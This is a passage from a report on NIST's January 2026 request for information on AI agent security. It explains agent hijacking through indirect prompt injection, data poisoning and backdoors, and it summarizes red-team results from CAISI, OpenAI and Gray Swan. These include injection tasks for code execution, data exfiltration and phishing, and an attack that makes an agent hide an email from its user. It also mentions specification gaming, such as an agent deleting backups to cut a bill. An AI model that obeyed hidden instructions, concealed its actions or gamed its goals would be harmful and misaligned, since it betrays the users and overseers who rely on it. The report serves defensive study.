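# The January 2026 NIST request for information on AI agent security

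## AI agents, CAISI and what a request for information does

On January 8, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to make AI agents secure. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as reading mail, editing files, running code or buying things for its user. CAISI made its request through a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency asks for facts and advice. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) imposed no duties and proposed no rule. CAISI wanted material for its security tests and for voluntary guidelines for companies.

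### How an agent works

NIST defined an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffold software that gives the model "tools to take a range of discretionary actions". Others define agents by what they do. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a short notice from the private institute that coordinates American standards work, describes systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act toward a goal without constant human intervention. NIST's definition is more useful for security because it separates the model that chooses actions from the software that carries them out.

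Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice in her mailbox and enter the amount in the company's accounts. The scaffold sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and a description of each available tool (search the mail, open a message, write to the ledger). The model can only send text back, but its developers have trained it to write tool calls, which give the name of a tool and the values to use in a fixed format. Here, its first call is a mail search for the supplier's name. The scaffold recognizes the call, runs the search with the worker's credentials and adds the result, as text, to everything that came before. It then sends all of this to the model, which picks the next action. The loop runs until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of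 steps.

The model selects actions, and the scaffold executes them. An agent can reach a file or an account only if somebody has given the scaffold access to it. After the model selects an action, other software or a person can block it before the scaffold executes it. The loop also creates a risk, because whatever a tool returns, including text written by strangers, becomes part of the model's next input.

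Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them, so one model's output may be another model's input. NIST noted that organizations can run such systems with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's mistake misinforms a reader, who may still notice it, but an agent may act on its mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices.

### Instructions and data in one stream

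Much of computer security depends on keeping instructions separate from data. For example, a website might insert whatever a visitor types in a form's "name" box directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a name can then make the database delete a table or reveal other people's records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the database language. They can reliably prevent it by having the website send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

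Language models have no separate input of this kind. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) that contains the developer's rules, the worker's request, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email. Scaffolds put markers between these parts, and developers train models to rank them, so that the developer's rules outrank the user's request and both outrank a web page. NIST listed this technique, the instruction hierarchy, among the novel defenses that organizations have begun to adopt. But training only makes a model likely to follow the ranking, and it can still fail on an input that nobody thought to try.

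Developers also cannot solve this problem by training models to ignore every instruction in a document, because people want agents that can answer the question in a customer's email or follow the setup steps in a software manual. Whether a sentence in an email is a legitimate request or an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model often has little information besides the text.

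Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content that an agent will read while working, such as a web page, a calendar invitation or the invoice in the example above. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.) If the agent then carries out the attacker's task, this is called agent hijacking. For example, white text on a white background at the foot of the invoice might tell the agent to forward the last hundred messages to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, the scaffold runs the tool call like any other, using the worker's credentials, so to the mail server it looks like an employee sending mail.

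Attackers can also tamper with a model long before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, they slip corrupted examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behavior planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a certain phrase or date. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but a dishonest developer could also train one in. Ordinary testing may well miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

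Computer security traditionally defines harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read information, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that systems and data are there when users need them. An agent that mails out the customer list breaches confidentiality, one that puts a false figure in the ledger breaches integrity, and one that wipes the server destroys availability. None of these definitions requires an attacker, so NIST could also ask about models that cause such harm without having been tampered with.

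Two of the precautions are much older than AI agents. Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read one supplier's mail and write to one ledger, so it should not be able to send mail. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, so that any damage from a bad action stays inside it. If properly built, both limits hold regardless of the model's output. They also make the agent less useful, because without permission to send mail, for example, it cannot answer messages.

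### NIST and the center with three names

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is mainly a scientific body. It develops measurements, tests and guidelines, and does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them. The legal provisions NIST cited as its authority for the request fit this role. They cover research on measuring AI systems and their robustness to attack, data compilation, a clearinghouse for scientific information, and help for industry in improving its products.

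Private companies may disregard NIST's guidelines, but federal law and White House policy require federal agencies to apply security controls from NIST's general catalog, SP 800-53, to their own information systems, and agencies pass such requirements on to contractors. Companies that want to sell to the government may also find voluntary practices hard to refuse. NIST reports that the center has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

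CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's unofficial wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the government announced it at the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. The institute drafted guidelines for AI developers and, with its British counterpart, tested a model before release.

On June 3, 2025, President Trump's Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. The department gave its reason in the headline of *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), which describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In slides about the change, NIST (2025) said the center would stay inside the agency and described it as industry's main government contact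 for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under the new name. This looks right for agent security, since the hijacking research that NIST credited to CAISI's staff in the 2026 notice dates from January 2025, when they still worked for the AI Safety Institute. The purposes around that work did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as the adoption of AI throughout the US economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The list does not include safety as such. The agent request fits most naturally under secure deployment, though NIST also justified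 it on grounds of adoption, arguing that people will not use agents they do not trust.

The third name came on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The White House argued that the old term suggests tools that merely copy human thinking, while the new one better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

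NIST last modified its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The center's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST does not explain the new name there, but the order is the obvious cause. The change seems to be only in wording. Trump's order defines SI by the existing legal definition of AI, and NIST still opens its description of the center's duties with the sentence from the 2025 slides, with "SI" in place of "AI". The agent request predates these changes and uses the name CAISI.

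### What a request for information is

An agency issues an RFI by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opening a docket, a numbered public file that holds the notice and the responses. The agent request's docket number is NIST-2025-0035. Anyone could upload a comment through regulations.gov until 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on March 9, 2026, sixty days after publication. NIST did not accept comments by post, fax or email. It asked for concrete examples and case studies, and for copies of any research that was not widely available.

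NIST also promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time "without change or redaction", and warned commenters to leave out anything confidential. These terms probably make the record less complete, because a company that knows of an unfixed security flaw in its own agent, or has suffered a break-in, has good reason not to say so in public. Commenters also select themselves, and NIST did not promise to check their claims before posting them. A docket like this is decent evidence of what organizations will recommend in public, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks on agents succeed.

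A request for information (RFI) collects comments without starting the formal process of making a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency with power to regulate normally starts that process by publishing the text or substance of a proposed rule. It then takes comments, addresses significant objections and issues a binding final rule. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court, and judges do strike down rules when an agency has ignored a serious objection. NIST promised to consider all relevant comments on its RFI, but it did not have to reply to them. Other agencies sometimes use an RFI as a first step toward a rule, but NIST has no general power to regulate AI developers, so binding requirements for agents would have to come from Congress or another agency.

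A draft guideline is closer to an RFI, since it also asks for comments and binds nobody by itself, but it gives commenters a text to work on. In November 2026 the center published one on a different subject, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from an AI system's help. It is open for comments until February 22, 2027. Commenters can object to a definition or suggest other wording, and can later compare the final version with the draft to see what happened to their suggestions. The process for a formal technical standard is stricter still, since a standards body usually puts the draft to a vote of its members. The agent RFI gave respondents only questions, which left them free to take the subject in any direction but makes the influence of any single comment hard to trace.

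NIST was careful about what it promised to do with the responses. It wrote in the notice that they "may inform" CAISI's work. Four days later, it wrote in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that they "will inform" future work on voluntary guidelines and best practices. It did not name a document or set a date in either place.

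## CAISI's experiments on hijacking agents

The Federal Register notice cites hijacking research from CAISI's technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which appeared on January 17, 2025 and which NIST last updated three weeks before the notice. CAISI tested a 2024 model that its developer has since replaced several times, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable today's agents are, though the lessons about how to test agents remain much more relevant.

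### The January 2025 study

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which people might use an agent (an office workspace, travel booking, the chat service Slack and banking) and supplies imitation tools for each. Every scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with an "injection task" that the attacker has hidden in data the agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the injection task. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documentation, the environment also measures how well agents do their ordinary work. This second measurement is necessary because an agent could resist every attack by ignoring all its mail, but it would then be useless.

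CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, and NIST released the resulting code as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. They added three kinds of injection task that they considered priority risks:

- Remote code execution: the agent downloads a program from an untrusted address and runs it, after which the attacker can run anything on the user's computer. CAISI gave the agent a command line in an isolated Linux environment that stood in for this computer.
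- Database exfiltration: the agent sends out user data in bulk, for example every file in the user's cloud storage.
- Automated phishing: the agent writes a personal email to everyone the user is due to meet, with a link to supposed meeting notes that the attacker could control.

CAISI frequently got the agent to carry out all three.

The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting the attacks already in AgentDojo, which made the test fairly hard. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then organized a red team (people who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). The red team developed new attacks against this model using a random selection of user tasks from the office workspace, then measured them on other workspace tasks it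 had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also succeeded on a separate set of tasks, so the attackers had not merely fitted their text to the examples they had. The attacks worked in the other three settings too, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the environment an agent works in. Since the model was the same throughout, the 11% success rate largely reflected the weakness of the old attacks. A company that had run only the public test would have underestimated its exposure by a factor of seven. The experiments don't show how often criminals succeed against agents in use, because the tools were imitations and a commercial product may have further defenses around the model.

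CAISI also objected to averaging success rates across tasks. It found an average of 57% across five injection tasks, but that figure hides differences in how often the attacks succeeded and how severe their consequences were. Four of the tasks were to send a harmless email to a stranger, download and run a malicious script, send the stranger a two-factor authentication code (the one-time code that confirms a login), and run a phishing campaign against the people the user was meeting that day. The fifth was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then deliver a ransom note. The script task had both a high success rate and severe consequences. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that its consequences still made it worth defending against.

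### What repetition adds

AgentDojo scores each attack on one attempt. But a model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work if repeated. CAISI therefore tried each of the five tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Simple probability suggests that the rise should have been larger. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

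1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 25 attempts (k), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. An agent that resists 95% of attacks is therefore still vulnerable if the attacker can retry freely. If each attempt has a 57% chance of success, the same formula puts the chance of 25 straight failures at less than one in a billion. CAISI's attacks should therefore have succeeded almost every time, but they failed in about a fifth of cases.

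The main reason is that an average rate mixes easy scenarios with hard ones. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, so its average success rate is 5%. After 25 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first but failed in the other nine. That is a success rate of about 10%, far below the 72% that the formula gives for a 5% rate. The curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so whenever p differs between scenarios, the true average after repeated attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

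Tests of newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for the 2025 Anthropic model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, where the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its September model Claude Fable 5.1, includes results for Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent. The table compares the measured rates, all without the optional safeguards against injection, with the formula's predictions.

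| Test | Rate per attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) |

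For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, presumably because attacks succeed early in the easier scenarios and only the resistant ones remain.

Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. Zorz (2026) warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. If an idea doesn't work on a model, trying a hundred rewordings of it is much less useful than trying a hundred new ideas.

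The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failure. A person who sees why an attempt failed can change approach. Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents reading it obey, the attacker can expect about ten victims, whether or not the successes are independent.

### The July 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent

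In July 2025, CAISI moved from simulated tools to a commercial product when it red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on a computer. OpenAI described the work that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

The team found two new traditional software vulnerabilities. It at first believed that the product's other protections would keep attackers from using them. It then found that agent hijacking could get past those protections, and combined the software flaws with hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where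 the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day after CAISI reported them.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting this as a success, and the figure of "approximately 50%" is imprecise without the number of trials. Still, the case shows the value of testing the software and the model together, which AgentDojo could not. A tester who looked only at the software would have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and one who looked only at the model would have missed what a hijacked agent could reach through them.

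### The Gray Swan competition

Public competitions can test more ideas than a small government red team because they bring in far more people. In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, supported by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced the results on March 18, nine days after NIST's comment period had closed, so commenters could not cite them.

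CAISI supported the red-teaming competition by contributing to the method of analysis and giving feedback on the scenarios and scoring, and it received the full data for use in its own tests. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 leading models, and about 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

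Participants faced 41 scenarios, four of them in a preliminary round excluded from the main results. The agent used tools such as email or shopping systems in 18 scenarios, wrote and edited code in 15, and operated a screen in eight. In each scenario, the participant controlled one fixed piece of content that the agent would read. In one example, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

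In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if software confirmed that the agent had performed the harmful action and an AI model judged that the agent's final answer to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Seven scenarios used only the software check and two used only the AI judge. Few users read an agent's full log of tool calls, so a hijacking that doesn't show in the final answer may go unnoticed. The concealment requirement also means the published rates undercount hijackings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also passed the AI judge's check, so its official rate is 8.5%.

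That was the highest rate of any model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 4.8%, and Anthropic's three models had the lowest rates that the paper singles out, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Even so, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

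The rate was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding had the lowest rate because its scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely. If so, the test's design explains part of the difference. The order also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 had their highest rates in computer use, at 16.2% and 1.1% respectively.

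More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Across the models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with hijacking rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test but differed widely in their resistance to hijacking. Training seems to matter more, though even Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection, was among the models breached.

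After the competition, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on strong models often worked on weak ones too, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its security. The organizers also found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They had removed exact duplicates from the data but not reworded copies, so the 8,648 successful attacks represent far fewer distinct ideas.

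Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition's success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organizers asked for companies' extra filters to be off. Real attackers rarely have these advantages. But the rates also include beginners' failed first attempts, while a serious attacker would send only the best attack. In the rerun of attacks that had already worked somewhere, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, so the competition's rates are not an upper bound for well-chosen attacks.

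The results should be read with caution for other reasons too. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced much of the result. The organizers ran most models without their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before acting. In the rerun, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off. The organizers also judged each attack only once per model, although many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design, but participants saw the models only under random aliases, so favoritism in the attacks is unlikely.

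### Hijacking rates in 2026

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan also turns the best attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic published results from it on September 1. The version Anthropic used had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. For the strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%.

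These comparisons favor Anthropic partly because of how the tests were run. Anthropic's models ran with the company's general misuse filters, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, while Gray Swan tested rivals through their public services, with whatever protections those included. The 0.1% also can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 0.5% from the competition, because the attacks and the counting method both changed.

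Other tests in 2026 gave higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark published in October, attacks on a mix of old and new models had an average success rate of 19.6% when an AI model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed rules did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

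The closest parallel to CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% comes from Anthropic's own report. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker, Shade, which improves its attacks by trial and error. Against Opus 5 as a coding agent, one version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Unlike CAISI in 2025, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was scored on, and Anthropic regards the result as a "highly permissive" stress test. Even so, changing only the attacker took a large 2026 model from apparently secure to nearly defenseless.

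Software around the model substantially reduced hijacking. With detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, although it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%. Without the detectors, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, and every successful attack came on a request that a misuse filter had passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filter had in effect made the system more vulnerable to hijacking, which is hard to discover by testing the model alone.

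In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic added a second layer that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 environments. But the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and had not been adapted to the new defenses, so the result may understate the risk, as CAISI's 11% figure did.

Anthropic has since replaced the model, announcing its successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gray Swan has begun to test complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for hijacking agents in the software that customers use.

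## The notice of January 8, 2026 and who answered it

CAISI's experiments had shown that attackers could hijack agents, but a red team cannot find out how the companies that build and use agents protect them, so CAISI had to ask. In the notice, which fills about three pages of the Federal Register, NIST explained why it wanted the information, described three kinds of risk, limited the scope and asked the public 24 questions.

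### Why NIST asked

NIST's economic reason was that insecure agents are less reliable and useful, so fewer people will adopt them and the United States will lose some of the competitive advantage that wide adoption could bring. NIST also warned that flaws in agents may in future endanger critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or cause "catastrophic harms to public safety", such as the development and use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and comparable threats.

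Weapons and critical infrastructure appear only in this background passage and not in any of the 24 questions, though part of one question covers agents that interact with machinery. Adoption has its own question, on whether security risks are keeping people from using agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), CAISI's report on the comments, found wide agreement that they are. But many commenters sell security products and had a commercial reason to say so.

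MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, saw the request as part of the Trump administration's effort to move NIST away from evaluating existential risks and toward security practices and measurement. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had said that NIST should concentrate on standards and measurements. The 24 questions fit MeriTalk's description well, but the background passage fits it less well because it discusses catastrophic weapons and models that pursue misaligned objectives.

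NIST cited two legal provisions as its authority. Congress passed the one on AI research (15 U.S.C. 278h-1(b)) in January 2021. The other (15 U.S.C. 272(b-c)) lists NIST's general functions. Neither lets NIST compel a company to answer.

### The three risks

NIST set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how a program checks passwords or manages its memory, and asked about risks that arise because the system contains a machine-learning model. The two are hard to separate in practice. CAISI's own attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking, so a commenter who followed the notice strictly would have described only the hijacking.

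The first risk is adversarial data, which can reach a model during use or training. The invoice with hidden instructions reaches it during use. To reach it during training, an attacker could publish hundreds of code samples with the same subtle flaw in a login page. If a developer trains a model on them, a coding agent built on that model could later write the flaw into a customer's website.

The next risk is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, gave an example relevant to NIST as a federal agency. Federal agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractor documents, and any of these could contain the trigger for a backdoor, which might be a phrase, a pattern or an invisible code. An agency could use an agent to sort its mail for months without trouble before a document containing the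 trigger arrived.

FDD also pointed to 824 malicious "skills" that the security firm Koi found on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give agents new abilities. These skills are dangerous, but they don't quite fit NIST's description, because a malicious add-on can cause harm even when nothing is wrong with the model.

The last risk NIST listed is that a model may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability even if it has not been compromised. One of its examples was specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. An agent asked to reduce a company's cloud storage bill, for instance, might delete the backups, which would lower the bill but leave the data unavailable after the next disk failure. NIST's other example was a model that pursues misaligned objectives, meaning goals that its developers or users did not intend. One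 of the main disputes among commenters was whether such failures are a security matter at all.

The notice grouped data poisoning with indirect prompt injection, as two ways of attacking a model through data. In its announcement four days later, NIST instead gave poisoning as an example of an "insecure model" and did not mention backdoors by name. The later grouping is more useful to a company that buys its model, because the company can restrict which documents its agent reads but cannot undo poisoning that happened before the purchase. It also avoids an overlap in the notice, where a backdoor planted by poisoning could fall under two headings.

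### Which systems the request covered

NIST limited the request to agents "capable of taking actions that affect external state", by which it meant persistent changes outside the agent system. It did not want general information on the security of generative AI, advice about chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act autonomously, or comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. Commenters could still raise any of these if they explained how it directly affected the security of agents.

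Suppose a company's chatbot answers employees' questions about vacation policy using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. An attacker who altered one of the documents could make the chatbot give wrong answers, but the chatbot is outside the request because it can't change any records. If the company then lets it book vacation days, the chatbot can change the personnel system and comes within the request, even though the model is the same.

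A chatbot that can also open web pages is harder to classify. A web address can contain data, so an attacker could trick the chatbot into requesting a page from the attacker's server with an employee's password in the address. The server would then have a copy of the password, even though the chatbot had only read a page and nothing in the company's systems had changed. NIST did not say whether such a copy counts as a persistent change. A test based on changes suits integrity and availability better than confidentiality, because information can be stolen without changing anything in the victim's systems.

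A coding agent easily meets the test because it edits files, runs programs and may publish its work, all of which can leave lasting changes. Some companies confine such an agent to a sandbox that they delete afterward, but they normally keep the code. The word "capable" also makes the test depend on what an agent could do, not on what it did in a particular session.

NIST excluded an agent that a criminal uses to break into a company's network, even though it changes things outside itself, because the agent is doing what its user wants and the security problem is the company's. If the same criminal hides instructions in an email and takes over the company's own agent, the request clearly covers the case. The difference is whether the attacker uses an agent or attacks one, though the stolen files may be identical. A criminal who talks a commercial agent out of its safety rules and then uses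 it to attack a third party is doing both, and a commenter could have made a fair argument for including that case.

NIST has kept the definition of an agent on which the request is based. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, October 2026 guidance that NIST wrote with the federal security agencies NSA and CISA, repeats it almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

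### The 24 questions

NIST arranged its questions in five groups and gave each question a letter. For respondents "with limited bandwidth", it named nine to answer first.

| Group | Lettered questions | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | (a) threats unique to agents; (b) how they vary with the model, tools and hosting; (c) whether they hold back adoption; (d) how they have changed and will change; (e) threats to systems of several agents | a, d |
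| 2. Protections | (a) controls on the model, on the system around it and through human oversight; (b) how their effectiveness varies; (c) how they may need to change; (d) patching and updating; (e) which existing cybersecurity guidelines apply | a, e |
| 3. Assessment | (a) finding threats during development and incidents after release; (b) assessing a particular system; (c) what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models; (d) documentation for users | a, b |
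| 4. Environments | (a) limiting what an agent can reach; (b) changing the environment and undoing unwanted actions; (c) dealings with outside people, machines and other agents; (d) monitoring; (e) how widely agents run on the open internet | a, b, d |
| 5. Additional considerations | (a) tools and guidance that would speed up good practice; (b) where government should collaborate; (c) research needs; (d) other countries' approaches; (e) lessons from other fields | none |

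The priority questions are mostly technical, and an organization could answer them by describing one of its own agents. NIST did not prioritize the questions about systems of several agents, an agent's dealings with outsiders, or what model developers should disclose. It also did not prioritize the question about adoption, although adoption was its main economic reason for asking.

In four of the questions, NIST asked how mature a method is, usually distinguishing research from practice. This was sensible, because academics have proposed many defenses for agents and a reader of their papers can't tell which of these defenses companies use. NIST asked something similar about "undoes, rollbacks, or negations", which are ways to reverse what an agent has done. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email, so the usefulness of these methods depends heavily on the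 agent's job.

The notice's only mention of anything mandatory is in the question about developers' disclosures. NIST asked which disclosures, "if made mandatory or public", might create new vulnerabilities. The wording invites commenters to explain the dangers of disclosure. But NIST also asked in the same question what information would help the companies that build on a model, and how the parties could keep it secure between them.

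None of the nine priorities comes from the fifth group, where NIST asked about research and the role of government, but commenters answered that group anyway. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists 72 filings and the questions each one addressed. Of these, 58 addressed at least one question from the fifth group, compared with 52 for the group on assessment, which contains two priorities. Intel answered only the fifth group. OpenAI answered all nine priorities and three other questions, two of them from the fifth group. The fifth group gave companies and trade associations their best opportunity to ask the government for something.

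### The documents NIST started from

With question 2(e), NIST asked which existing guidelines are most relevant to agents, how widely companies follow them and where they may not be appropriate. Besides its January 2025 post on hijacking, NIST cited six of its own publications as a starting point:

- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) classifies the attacks on machine-learning systems and the defenses against them.
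- The *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI 100-1) is NIST's general guide to managing risks from AI. It describes what makes AI "secure and resilient" and covers how to assess security.
- The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) applies the framework to generative AI. In a short overview, NIST (2024) described it as covering 12 risks, with actions that organizations can take against them.
- *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is a draft for AI developers on keeping people from misusing their models, including by using agents for cyberattacks.
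- SP 800-218A extends NIST's guide to secure software development to generative AI, partly because malicious training data can compromise a system.
- SP 800-53 is the general catalog of security and privacy controls, which NIST also cited for its glossary.

None of the six is mainly about agents. The draft on misuse fits least well, because NIST had told commenters not to discuss the use of agents for cyberattacks. NIST may have cited the draft to show that it was already dealing with that subject elsewhere.

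NIST also left out some of its own publications that commenters considered important. It named zero trust architecture as a useful practice but did not cite SP 800-207, its guide to the subject. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely for being inside the company's network. NIST cited nothing on digital identity or incident response either. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters cited NIST's guides to all three subjects, along with outside references such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

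### How many people commented

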